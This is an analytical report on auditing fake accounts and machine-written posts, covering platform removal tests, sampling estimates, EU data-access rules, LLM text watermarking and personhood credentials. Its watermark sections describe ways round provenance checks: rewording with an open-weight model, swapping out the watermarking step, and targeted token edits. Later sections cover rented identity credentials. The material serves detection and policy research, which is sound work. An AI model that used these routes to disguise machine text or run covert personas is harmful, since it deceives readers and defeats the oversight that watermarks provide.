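The largest audits buy engagement from fake accounts instead of creating the accounts. NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research body in Riga, has run six such tests since 2019. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) describes the latest. The team published 126 non-political posts from 28 of its own accounts between September and November 2025, then paid ten sellers a few hundred euros for likes, comments, shares, views and followers. It identified 30,011 fake accounts that delivered this engagement and checked five weeks later which still existed.

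| Platform | Fake accounts gone after five weeks | Fake engagement left after four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96% | 70% |
| X | 82% | 43% |
| YouTube | 55% | 56% |
| Bluesky | 55% | 100% |
| Facebook | 39% | 79% |
| Instagram | 22% | 84% |
| TikTok | 4% | 68% or 83% |

The average removal rate was 50.4%, up from 13% in 2024. This average gives each platform equal weight, so it doesn't mean that half of the 30,011 accounts were removed. X and the Russian network VKontakte raise it considerably, and the other five platforms average 35%.

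Removing an account also does not necessarily remove the engagement it produced. VKontakte deleted nearly all the accounts but left most of their engagement in place, and Bluesky left all of it, so readers would still have seen the inflated numbers.

The removal rate can be wrong in either direction. It may be too high because a seller can close an account that the platform never noticed. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) handles a similar ambiguity about missing tweets by using tweets lost to account suspensions as a minimum for the platform's removals and all missing tweets as a maximum. An account's silence is even weaker evidence of removal. *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* (2026) looked up 5,000 accounts on X and found that suspension was slightly less common among those that had vanished from its data stream than among those that had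 stayed.

The removal rate may be too low because it covers only accounts that lasted long enough to deliver something. Sellers delivered about 96% of orders within 72 hours in 2024 and 76.5% in 2025. If some orders went undelivered because platforms blocked the accounts before they could act, the removal rate doesn't count those blocks.

The price of fake accounts is another measure of a platform's defences. A fake account cost 0.8 cents on Instagram, 1.3 cents on X and about 72 cents on VKontakte. If these accounts survive as often as those in the experiment, an account that lasts five weeks costs about 1 cent on Instagram, 7 cents on X and €18 on VKontakte. An auditor can compare these costs without knowing how many fake accounts exist.

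The results are most relevant to crude amplification, such as selling likes, which doesn't require an account to hold a conversation. The same accounts boosted political content on every platform except Instagram, so political clients may well use these services. Cyabra, a company that contributed to the report, describes newer fake accounts that tailor their comments to a discussion and connect with real users. Platforms might catch those at very different rates from accounts used for crude amplification.

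### Planting accounts that a model runs

In *Social Media Bot Policies*, Radivojevic, McAleer and colleagues at the University of Notre Dame (2024) tested accounts closer to machine personas. They registered accounts by hand on eight platforms, then used a program to log in and publish a post generated by OpenAI's models. X, Reddit, Mastodon and LinkedIn took no action. Facebook and Instagram each suspended three accounts before a fourth succeeded, and Threads, which depends on Instagram, then asked for a phone number. The posts that got through were still online when the checks ended on 31 July 2024.

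The researchers concluded that all eight platforms had failed to stop their bots, but the test was too limited to support that conclusion. A platform that catches 90% of such accounts would still miss a single test account 10% of the time. On Reddit, the program posted in a forum the team had created, where it broke no rule. Nearly every post consisted of the word "test", so text detectors had nothing to detect.

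The suspensions are more informative. If a platform removes a fraction p of new accounts, an operator needs an average of 1/(1 − p) attempts to get one through, or four attempts if the platform removes 75%. The researchers suspect that repeated logins triggered the suspensions, a problem an operator could easily correct.

The NATO centre's own 28 accounts provide a little more evidence. Two months after the test began, Bluesky had removed all four of the centre's accounts on its platform, and X had removed two of four. With so few accounts, Bluesky's result is consistent with a true removal rate of 40%.

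In the most realistic test, which was unintentional, Reddit shadowbanned 62% of the Zurich team's accounts (95% interval about 44–78%). Those accounts argued with real people, as an auditor would want planted accounts to do. But the figure comes from one forum and one team, and a more practised operator might have lost fewer accounts.

Shadowbans also complicate the count, because a hidden account looks normal to its owner. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) compared its accounts' activity with records requested from TikTok under EU privacy law. The records matched the videos watched almost exactly but lacked most of the likes and follows. These gaps did not prove that TikTok had restricted the accounts, because the same actions were missing for ordinary users who used only the website. An auditor can check more directly by using an unconnected account to look for the planted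 posts.

That study was testing TikTok's recommendations, so bans were an obstacle. TikTok banned five of the study's accounts towards the end of the audit and 15 more afterwards, and bans made the test impossible in Italy. The researchers want platforms to exempt legitimate audit accounts. An exemption would ruin an audit of removals, which measures bans. The auditor could instead give a regulator a sealed list of the accounts beforehand, to prove later that they were part of a test.

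### Ethics and gaming

A planted account that only posts "test" harms nobody, but it reveals little about personas. Imitating a persona well, for example by arguing about abortion for six months, means deceiving everyone who replies. An auditor who ran 1,800 such accounts in a real debate would be conducting an influence operation.

The Notre Dame team consulted its university's ethics board and did not interact with other users. The NATO centre avoided politics, but it still paid the sellers. Latvian financial investigators traced about $265,000 in payments over two years to one of these sellers, apparently based in Russia. Auditors could get closer to real conditions in a forum whose members had agreed in advance to some planted accounts. The platform's automatic systems would face realistic behaviour, and only informed volunteers would talk with these accounts.

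Platforms can also defeat an audit by treating the auditor's accounts differently from other accounts. When the NATO centre showed TikTok a sample of the manipulated posts, TikTok removed the fake activity from those posts and left it on the others. A platform that recognised planted accounts early could remove them all and report a high removal rate. The auditor should keep most of the accounts secret until the test is over.

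For the same reason, removals after a report don't measure detection. Democracy Reporting International found 735 TikTok accounts impersonating parties or candidates around five elections in 2024 and 2025, and TikTok removed 78.9% of them after receiving the reports. This shows that TikTok often acts on a specific complaint, but the organisation had already detected the accounts. In the NATO test, no platform removed more than a quarter of the reported accounts within five days. Those accounts had already stayed up for five weeks, so they were probably harder cases.

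### Random samples and the Twitter dispute

A random sample avoids the problem of resemblance because it uses actual accounts rather than planted ones. The auditor draws accounts at random from a complete list, has reviewers investigate each one and calculates the share that are false. With 9,000 accounts and a true share of 5%, the sampling error is only about half a percentage point either way. The main drawback is the labour required. If two reviewers each spend 20 minutes on every account, the work takes 6,000 hours.

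Twitter used this method to estimate how many of its accounts were false. In 2022 Elon Musk agreed to buy the company for about $44 billion, then tried to withdraw, arguing that it had understated that number. *Twitter v. Musk* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2022) reproduces a court filing with both sides' claims. Twitter had estimated that false or spam accounts made up fewer than 5% of its *monetizable daily active users* (mDAU), the accounts that logged in on a given day through the website, a paid product or an app able to show advertisements. Reviewers checked 100 mDAU a day, about 9,000 a quarter.

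Twitter's quarterly sample of 9,000 accounts was large enough if Twitter drew it at random, so Musk's side was wrong to object that 100 accounts a day was a tiny fraction of some 238 million daily users. Musk's side ran Botometer on Twitter's stream of public activity and concluded that a third of visible accounts, and therefore at least 10% of mDAU, might be false.

The two sides were measuring different populations. Most mDAU accounts did not appear in the public stream because their users were only reading, while some accounts in the stream did not count as mDAU. If visible accounts made up 30% of daily users and no silent account was false, a false-account rate of one third among visible accounts would equal 10% of all daily users. Twitter's figure also left out much of the spam it had already caught. Techdirt's *Twitter Whistleblowing Report Actually Seems To Confirm Twitter’s Legal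 Argument* explains that the company sampled accounts only after other checks had tried to remove spam from the mDAU count.

The list from which an auditor draws accounts is called the *sampling frame*, and a bad one can bias even a large sample. According to Fortune (2022), Musk had said his team would check 100 random followers of Twitter's own account. That would have measured the share of false accounts only among those followers. *Just Another Day on Twitter* (2023), which collected a full day of tweets, notes that a frame built from public activity also misses accounts that exist only to inflate follower counts. The paper concludes that a fair estimate requires the company's internal database.

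The two sides also counted different things. Botometer is designed to detect automation, while Twitter was counting false and spam accounts. Botometer had rated Musk's own account as a likely bot. Kaicheng Yang, Botometer's developer, called the 33% claim misleading, according to *Unmasking Social Bots* (2024). False positives could account for much of the gap. The 29 false alarms that Gallwitz and Kreil cite came from a sample of 500 accounts. The resulting error rate of 5.8% is higher than the share of false and spam accounts that Twitter reported.

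Parag Agrawal, then Twitter's chief executive, argued that outsiders could not reproduce the company's estimate because they lacked the private data its reviewers could use and could not tell which accounts counted as mDAU on a given day, Digital Trends reported. That is a good reason to distrust Musk's figure, but it also means the public had to take Twitter's on trust. Twitter itself warned that its reviewers used "significant judgment" and that the true number could be higher. Musk completed the purchase in October 2022, before a trial could test either estimate.

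An auditor can measure how often reviewers miss false accounts by secretly mixing planted ones into their queue. If the reviewers spot 60 of 100 planted accounts and judge 3% of the sampled accounts to be false, the Rogan–Gladen correction gives an estimated 5% share of false accounts, assuming the reviewers never mistake an honest account for a false one.

Even perfect reviewers could miss a small operation. If none of 9,000 sampled accounts is false, the true share could still be 0.033%, or about 79,000 of 238 million accounts. Sampling within one debate helps, but it can still miss an operation. If reviewers check 300 of a debate's 10,000 participants and find no personas, there could still be about 100, three times as many as the Zurich team used.

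Sampling *views* instead of accounts works better for rare but prominent personas. The auditor draws random views of posts and investigates the account that wrote each post. An account with a thousand times the views is a thousand times as likely to be drawn, so the sample estimates the share of what people read that comes from false accounts. An operator could lower this estimate by spreading the same audience over accounts that reviewers find more convincing, but leaving out thousands of idle accounts would not lower it.

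Outsiders could once build their own sampling frame of Twitter accounts because Twitter gave each user a number below 2³², about 4.3 billion. For *Discovery, Retrieval, and Analysis of 'Star Wars' botnet in Twitter* (2017), researchers tried a random 1% of these numbers and obtained 6 million English-language accounts. They discovered a botnet by chance when they looked at where the accounts' tweets came from. This method works only if enough of the possible numbers belong to existing accounts; otherwise, the auditor needs the platform's list of accounts.

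### Access under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to some of this data. Its strictest rules cover platforms that reach at least 10% of the EU's population, or about 45 million people, each month. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, reports that the European Commission added Reddit to the list of these platforms in August 2026. They must assess *systemic risks*, which include harm to civic discourse and elections, so a study of machine participation in a political debate should qualify for data access.

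Article 40 of the Act gives researchers two ways to request platform data. Under paragraph 12, they apply to the platform for data that is already public, such as posts. Under paragraph 4, they apply to a national regulator for data that is not public. Detailed rules for this second route took effect in late October 2025.

*Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) summarises the conditions from a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS. Applicants must work at an academic institution, though not necessarily in the EU, and have no commercial interest. They must study a systemic risk in the EU, show that they cannot get the data from public sources, and meet detailed privacy and security standards. Each platform requires a separate application. The regulator in the country where the platform is established decides, and for most large platforms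 that country is Ireland. By mid-September 2026, nearly 11 months after the rules took effect, regulators had approved no requests under paragraph 4.

Researchers also have to request data without knowing what a platform holds. Platforms must publish catalogues of their data, but Weller called the existing ones superficial. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, points out that neither the Act nor the detailed rules define "data", and that platforms interpret it as aggregated, anonymised datasets that they have prepared in advance. Aggregated data would be of little use for most of the estimates that matter here:

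| What researchers want to estimate | Records they need |
|---|---|
| Removal rate for planted accounts | Date and reason for each removal or restriction |
| Total number of fake accounts | Removals in the same period, by type of account, and successful appeals |
| Share of accounts that are false | A complete list to sample from, and login records for the sampled accounts |
| Whether one operator runs a group | Devices, networks and exact times for the group and for comparable users |
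| Effect on opinion | *Exposure logs*, which record the posts each user's feed displayed |

Platforms would also have to preserve the posts of removed accounts. If the posts disappear with the accounts, researchers can study only the operations that the platform missed.

The Commission has enforced the public-data route more visibly. It can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. In December 2025, in its first decision that a platform had broken the Act, it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. In July 2026 it accepted X's plan to comply and gave the company six months to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026), so researchers will not know before early 2027 whether the fine has improved access.

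The Act also requires large platforms to publish yearly risk assessments and pay for independent audits. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) calls these documents lengthy and hard to understand. The auditors would be well placed to plant accounts and check random samples because they already have a legal basis to examine the platform's systems. A removal rate measured the same way on every platform would be much easier to compare than descriptions of each company's safeguards.

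### Privacy and incentives

These records are sensitive. An exposure log can reveal a user's politics or illness, and a device record can identify an anonymous dissident. A random sample also puts mostly innocent people under investigation. If 5% of 9,000 sampled accounts are false, reviewers examine the private data of 8,550 genuine users.

Platforms can reduce the privacy risk by replacing device numbers with random codes, which still show when two accounts share a phone. They can also run the researchers' program on their own computers and return only the totals, but the researchers then have to trust that the platform used complete data. Auditors can partly check this with planted accounts. If an auditor secretly created 200 accounts and only 150 appear in the records for a period when all 200 were active, the records are incomplete.

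Platforms have reasons to resist such checks. Advertisers pay to reach people, so every account an auditor shows to be fake reduces the audience a platform can sell. Musk's side alleged that Twitter's executive bonuses depended partly on mDAU, an allegation Twitter dismissed as irrelevant to the merger. Disclosure can also make a company look worse than a competitor that discloses less. TikTok removed the smallest share of fake accounts in the NATO test, but it published the most detailed reports and was the only platform to discuss the results. X removed 82% and published no enforcement report during the test.

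Some disclosures can discourage deception without giving researchers access to private files. *Location transparency reduces activity by accounts misrepresenting their location on X* (2026) reports that X's public location labels had this effect. But operators who know that their location will be shown can try to fake it, for example by routing their connections through another country. An auditor who relies on the labels would then need to plant accounts with false locations to find out how often the labels are wrong.

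## Marking text at its source and verifying people

Auditors know where planted accounts came from because they created them. Companies that run language models could similarly show which text their models wrote, without guessing from style, by marking the text or keeping a copy. Platforms could also avoid relying on style by asking for proof that a different person is behind each account.

### How a watermark works

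A *watermark* is a statistical pattern that a provider puts into text as its model generates it. Checking for the pattern takes a secret key. The easiest version to follow is the green-list scheme, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced in 2023 and which Xie, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Debiasing Watermarks for Large Language Models via Maximal Coupling*, explain as background to their own method:

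1. Before the model picks each token, a program combines the key with the last few tokens and uses the result to choose a fraction γ of the vocabulary. These tokens form the green list, and the rest are red.
2. The model multiplies the probability of every green token by e^δ, then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
3. A detector with the key reconstructs the lists and counts the green tokens, g, in a text of T tokens.

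Someone who writes without the key uses green tokens at a rate of about γ, by luck. The detector therefore computes how far the count exceeds that rate, in standard deviations:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

If γ is 0.5 and a text of 200 tokens contains 130 green ones, z is 30/7.07, or 4.2. About one human text in 75,000 would score that high. A 30-token post with the same 65% of green tokens has a z of about 1.6. Roughly one human post in 20 would reach that score. Pooling seven such posts from one account raises z to 4.3.

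The pattern also depends on the model having more than one plausible next word. With δ set to 2, green tokens that together had a 50% probability rise to 88%. But a single red token that had a 99% probability only falls to 93%, so the model still usually writes it. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of the word that follows "Principia" in the title of Newton's most famous book. Only one word is correct there, so a watermark has no alternatives to favor.

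Favouring green tokens slightly distorts the model's choices. Newer schemes avoid this by changing only the source of the randomness. In the *Gumbel-max* watermark, the key and the preceding tokens assign each candidate token w a random-looking number U(w) between 0 and 1, and the model picks the token with the highest value of log U(w)/P(w), where P(w) is the token's ordinary probability. Averaged over keys, each token still appears with probability P(w), but the chosen tokens tend to have high values of U(w). The average is 0.67 for a chosen token with a probability of 0.5 and 0.99 for one with a probability of 0.01, compared with 0.5 for any token in human writing. Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind method that works on the same principle.

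The great advantage of a watermark is that the analyst knows the false positive rate in advance. The rate should also be the same for every group, because the watermark's key, unlike an ordinary detector, does not depend on anyone's writing habits. For this rate to hold, the detector should count repeated contexts only once, since a stock phrase gets the same result every time it appears.

Watermarking removes the lower limit that an uncertain false positive rate sets on the machine share that can be detected in a discussion. Suppose a docket has 100,000 comments of 200 tokens each, and 1% of them carry a green-list watermark that makes 65% of their tokens green. The docket would then contain 50.15% green tokens instead of 50%, which over 20 million tokens is an excess of 13 standard deviations. An analyst would first have to remove copies of form letters, because they repeat the same contexts.

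Anthropic points out that every word of a translation by Claude carries the mark, so if a citizen writes a letter in Spanish and has Claude translate it into English, the letter will test positive. A letter in which Claude only corrected the punctuation probably will not.

### Watermarks after editing

Changing one token can damage the evidence at several positions, because the detector uses the preceding tokens to reconstruct each random number. If each number depends on the previous four tokens and an editor replaces 5% of tokens at random, about 77% of positions (0.95⁵) keep both their own token and the four before it.

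Li, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Detection of Watermarks for Large Language Models Under Human Edits*, measured how editing affects detection of a Gumbel-max watermark in 400-token texts, at a false positive rate of 1%. The usual test caught 87.8% of the unedited texts. After the researchers replaced 5% of the tokens with synonyms, it caught 64.7%, and when they replaced the 5% with the strongest signals, it caught 30.2%. An attacker would need the watermark key, or something close to it, to find those tokens. The model was small and ran at a setting that made its word choices predictable, so even the unedited texts carried a weak watermark.

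Part of the loss comes from the test. Adding up the evidence from all the tokens lets the edited ones drown out the rest. Li and colleagues instead compare the whole distribution of the tokens' p-values with the one expected from human writing, much as higher criticism does for sparse mixtures. They describe a long text by two numbers, p and q. A fraction n^(−p) of its n tokens still carries the watermark, and the model's favourite next token has a probability of about 1 − n^(−q). Their test works whenever

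2p + q < 1

and no test works when 2p + q is above 1. Tests that add up the evidence need p + q to be below 1/2. For a rough idea of the difference, take 10,000 tokens and a model whose favourite token has an 84% chance, so that q is 0.2. The better test can then succeed when about 2.5% of the tokens still carry the mark, whereas a sum needs about 6.3%. These are limits for very long texts. In their own experiments with a different watermark, Xie and colleagues found the simple sum more robust when texts were short.

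Finding out which words a model supplied is harder than detecting that it supplied some. Blanchet, Cai and colleagues (2026) prove in *Optimal Watermark Localization in Mixed-Source Large Language Model Texts* that a text can contain enough evidence to show that some watermarked tokens survive, but not enough to identify any of them reliably. They also show that no rule that scores each position separately can sort all the tokens correctly. To catch nearly every watermarked token, such a rule must accept weak evidence, and it then flags too many unmarked tokens.

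An investigator can still calculate a minimum for the watermarked proportion. With γ at 0.5, suppose 56% of a long document's tokens are green. The model must have written at least 12% of the text, because even if all its tokens were green, it would take that share to reach 56% (0.12 × 1 + 0.88 × 0.5 = 0.56). If the model's text is known to be 65% green, the estimate becomes 40%. The investigator can calculate the minimum without knowing anything about the model, using only the rate of green tokens in human text, which the key fixes.

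He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text*, give minimum estimates of the watermarked share of a passage that remain valid even when a reader chooses which passages to check after seeing the evidence. Otherwise, a reader who picked the most suspicious paragraph would overstate the model's part in it. They tried the method on a 5,454-token technical review that combined published human text with 2,095 lightly edited tokens from a model. The method detected the watermark in the document and gave minimums for selected passages. The same calculation would suit a long public comment in which only the personal story or the legal argument matters to the agency. A low minimum would not show that a person wrote the passage, because editing can erase the watermark from machine-written text.

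### The duty to mark text in the European Union

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable way and make it detectable. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026 for new systems, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026) gave systems already on the market until 2 December. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reports that this period has now ended and that fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

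The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) sets out the details. Companies that follow it can use it to show that they comply, while others have to justify their own methods. The code exempts "very short text" from watermarking but requires a watermark in free-form text of more than 200 tokens, so many replies on social media may carry none. Providers must offer a free detector, but for free-form text they may restrict it to verified experts, such as regulators, journalists and independent researchers, because the results are less reliable. By 2 February 2027 they must also make their detectors work together in some way, which would spare an agency from consulting each company separately.

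Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed. The European Commission's list does not include xAI or the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, though the legal duty applies in the EU whether or not a company signs. Practice has varied among the signatories. By early December 2026, Anthropic's watermark covered its current Claude models and many older ones worldwide, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, and the company was giving eligible organisations private access to the detector. In August, Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reported that OpenAI's efforts still focused mainly on images and audio.

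"Deployers", the organisations and people who use AI systems, have a separate duty to label some published text. The press-technology body IPTC notes that the definition excludes personal, non-professional use. A citizen who sends an agency a letter written with a chatbot therefore has no duty to label it. A covert operator may well have that duty but is unlikely to obey it.

### How operators can avoid or abuse the mark

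Anyone who downloads an open-weight model controls the program that picks its tokens and can replace a watermarking step with ordinary random choice. The first draft of the EU code suggested that developers build the mark into the weights during training, as Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025) describes. The final code only encourages model-level watermarking. A mark in the weights would be fragile, since Gu and colleagues reported in 2023 that further training on ordinary text can remove a watermark a model has learned.

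An operator who prefers a watermarked commercial model can use it to draft the arguments and then reword them with an open-weight model. Anthropic acknowledges that replacing every word removes the watermark. The rewording costs little, and several of the operators exposed in 2026 already ran open-weight models.

Watermark detection mostly identifies text from people who aren't trying to hide their use of AI. Suppose a docket has 1,000 machine-written letters, 800 from citizens who used well-known chatbots that watermark their text and 200 from an operator with an unmarked model. A detector that catches 90% of the watermarked letters will flag 720 of the citizens' letters and none of the operator's. If the agency discarded every flagged letter, the operator's share of the docket would grow.

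A watermark can also mislead when it is present. A mark that survives light editing will still be there after someone changes "support" to "oppose". Someone who wants to discredit an opponent's letter can also ask Claude to reword it, then circulate the result under the opponent's name. A positive result from a detector is therefore good evidence that the model produced much of the wording, but poor evidence of who used the model or why.

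### Matching text against providers' records

A provider could instead store its models' outputs and search them for a suspect text. The search would compare meanings as well as exact words, to allow for rewording. Krishna, Song and colleagues tested this in 2023 with a database of 15 million outputs. The search detected 80–97% of the texts they had paraphrased, with a false positive rate of 1%.

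A larger database produces more accidental matches. If a suspect text has a chance p of matching any one unrelated output, its chance of matching at least one of N outputs is about Np when Np is small. With 10 billion outputs on file, a false positive rate of 1% requires p to be one in a trillion. A distinctive 300-word letter might meet that standard, but a short comment such as "I completely agree" could not. Searching only outputs from the hour before a post appeared would help, because N would be much smaller.

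Matching a text to a provider's outputs may reveal which customer received it, whereas Claude's watermark carries no information about the user. If 50 letters signed by 50 people all match outputs that one customer received, that is strong evidence of central direction, though a legitimate campaign could have drafted the letters for its members.

The same records would contain confidential drafts, medical questions and political opinions. Even a detector that returns only "yes" or "no" could leak information from them, since someone who guessed the wording of an anonymous complaint could check whether it had passed through a chatbot. The EU code makes logging optional, and a provider that uses it must still use other marks. Users must be able to control what the provider records and for how long, which protects citizens but also lets an operator limit the evidence available to a search. Searching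 a provider's records also can't detect text from a model that the operator runs on their own computer.

### Why one party can hold many identities

A forum that cannot establish who wrote a post might still want to know whether 50 accounts belong to 50 people. Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) why this is hard to determine when participants know one another only through messages. In a *Sybil attack*, one party uses many false identities.

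Without a trusted authority, a system can require each identity to prove that it has some resource of its own, for instance by solving a puzzle that takes a computer one minute. The test has to be easy enough for the weakest honest participant. If an attacker has ρ times as much computing power as that participant, the attacker can pass as ρ (rounded down) participants at once. If the system tests identities at different times, the attacker can reuse the same computer to pass as any number of participants.

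Asking existing members to vouch for new ones doesn't solve the problem. If three members' approval is enough to admit someone, an attacker with three false identities can use them to admit any number of others. Douceur concluded that, without a central authority, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions, such as that all participants have equal resources and are tested simultaneously.

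The result shows that false identities are possible, but they aren't necessarily cheap, since phone checks and account bans still cost operators money. These checks don't establish that each account belongs to a different person, because an operator can buy more phones and pay for the time to replace banned accounts. To know that two accounts belong to different people, a forum has to rely on someone who has verified the people themselves.

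### How personhood credentials work

*Proof of personhood* is a credential showing that an account belongs to a distinct human being, ideally without showing which one. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues set out a general design in *Personhood Credentials* (2024). It requires that an issuer give each person at most one credential and that nobody be able to trace how the person uses it, even if the issuer and the websites work together.

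These requirements sound contradictory, but cryptography can reconcile them:

1. An issuer checks that an applicant is a real person who has not enrolled before. It might use a passport, a meeting in person or a scan of the body.
2. The applicant's phone creates a secret number, and the issuer certifies it without seeing it.
3. When the person joins a forum, the phone combines the secret with the forum's name to produce a pseudonym. The calculation always gives the same result for that forum, and nobody can run it backwards to find the secret.
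4. The phone sends the pseudonym with a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a certified secret produced it and reveals nothing else.
5. The forum refuses the application if it already has an account under that pseudonym.

A second forum receives a different pseudonym, so the two cannot tell that they have a member in common.

With several issuers, one person may obtain several credentials. If each person can hold up to k credentials and the forum allows up to L accounts per credential, then N accounts require credentials from at least N/(kL) people. The Zurich team's 34 accounts on r/ChangeMyView would have required credentials from 34 people if both limits were one. With three issuers, and so up to three credentials per person, 12 people would have been enough. If the forum had also allowed three accounts per credential, the team would have needed only four people.

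### What exists so far

The largest system built for this purpose is World ID, developed by a company that OpenAI's Sam Altman co-founded. A device photographs a person's irises to check that they have not enrolled before, and an app then proves this to other services without giving the person's name. World ID had enrolled about 12 million people by the spring of 2025. In March 2024 Spain ordered the company to stop collecting scans, and in January 2025 Brazil barred it from paying people for them.

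Other projects provide parts of the design. In 2025 Google added zero-knowledge proofs to its digital wallet so that people could prove their age without revealing who they are. That protects privacy but does not stop one adult from opening 50 accounts. A 2024 EU law requires member states to offer a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. When the largest platforms require users to identify themselves, they must let them use the wallet to do so. The law allows pseudonyms, but a group of cryptographers warned in 2024 that the planned technology would let services link a person's separate uses of the wallet.

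Reddit moved in this direction after the Zurich experiment became public. In May 2025, its chief executive, Steve Huffman, said that the site would need to know whether users were human and would use outside services to help find out, but that it did not want to know their names.

### Machine text, rented credentials and missing documents

A verified person can paste in a chatbot's reply and pass every check. The post is still machine participation, but readers can count it as one person's voice, and a limit on posts per account keeps the volume to what one person might write. California's new law draws a line close to this one. The volunteers in a cyborg propaganda campaign would also pass. Unlike a text detector, credentials can show how many people are behind a set of posts, regardless of who or what wrote them, but not how many of those people made up their own minds.

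Rented credentials make even that count less reliable. Press reports in 2023 described a black market in World ID credentials at around $30 each. At that price, 10,000 would cost $300,000, while 10,000 ordinary fake accounts that survive five weeks on X cost about €700 at the prices in the NATO centre's test. The higher price would stop many small operators, but a campaign as well funded as the broadband industry's on net neutrality, which cost $4.2 million, could afford it. An issuer can make renting harder by periodically asking holders to show their faces again. People who rent out their credential would lose their own place on a forum, but that wouldn't matter to those who never visit it.

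Credentials also make bans last. An operator can normally replace a banned account in minutes, but a pseudonym tied to a credential stays banned from that forum, and replacing it requires another person's credential. If a platform caught 62% of an operator's accounts, as Reddit did with the Zurich team's, the operator would need an average of 2.6 credentials for each account that survived. Permanent bans would be cruel to people banned by mistake, so the platform would need a reliable appeals process.

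Issuers can also cheat. A government that runs influence operations could certify thousands of people who do not exist. A forum could refuse that government's credentials, but that would also shut out the country's real citizens, including its dissidents.

Many people could not get a credential based on official documents. The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people have no official proof of identity. Others have documents but share a phone, or have good reason to avoid contact with the authorities. Iris scans don't require documents, but people need a scanner nearby and have to trust the company that runs it. Letting only verified people comment would exclude some personas, but also many of the people officials already hear from least.

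### The case for anonymity

Anonymous argument is older than the internet. Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay defended the proposed US constitution under the single name "Publius", so readers could not tell how many people wrote the essays. In 1995 the US Supreme Court upheld the right of Margaret McIntyre, an Ohio woman, to hand out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. An employee who criticises an employer or a patient who describes an illness might speak only if nobody can connect their words with their name.

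From 2007, South Korea required users of large websites to verify their identities before posting. The Constitutional Court unanimously struck down the rule in 2012, finding that it restricted speech without clearly reducing illegal posts.

Supporters of personhood credentials reply that their design avoids this trade-off because the forum learns only that a member is unique. This protects members better than a real-name rule does, but network addresses and writing style can still expose them. Desai and colleagues found that a frontier model could identify who wrote most comments by very active Reddit users, so two accounts may be linkable even when their pseudonyms are not. People also use throwaway accounts to keep a painful story apart from their usual posts on the same forum. A limit of one account per person would prevent this. A limit of three would allow it, but would also let every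 rented credential support three personas.

Forums and agencies could make verification optional and publish separate counts of verified and unverified submissions. If 6,000 of 20,000 letters came with credentials from an issuer that gives each person only one, officials would know that 6,000 different people's credentials backed those letters and that the other 14,000 were unverified. They could still read every letter for its arguments. However, readers might start to treat unverified people as machines, which would make verification effectively mandatory.
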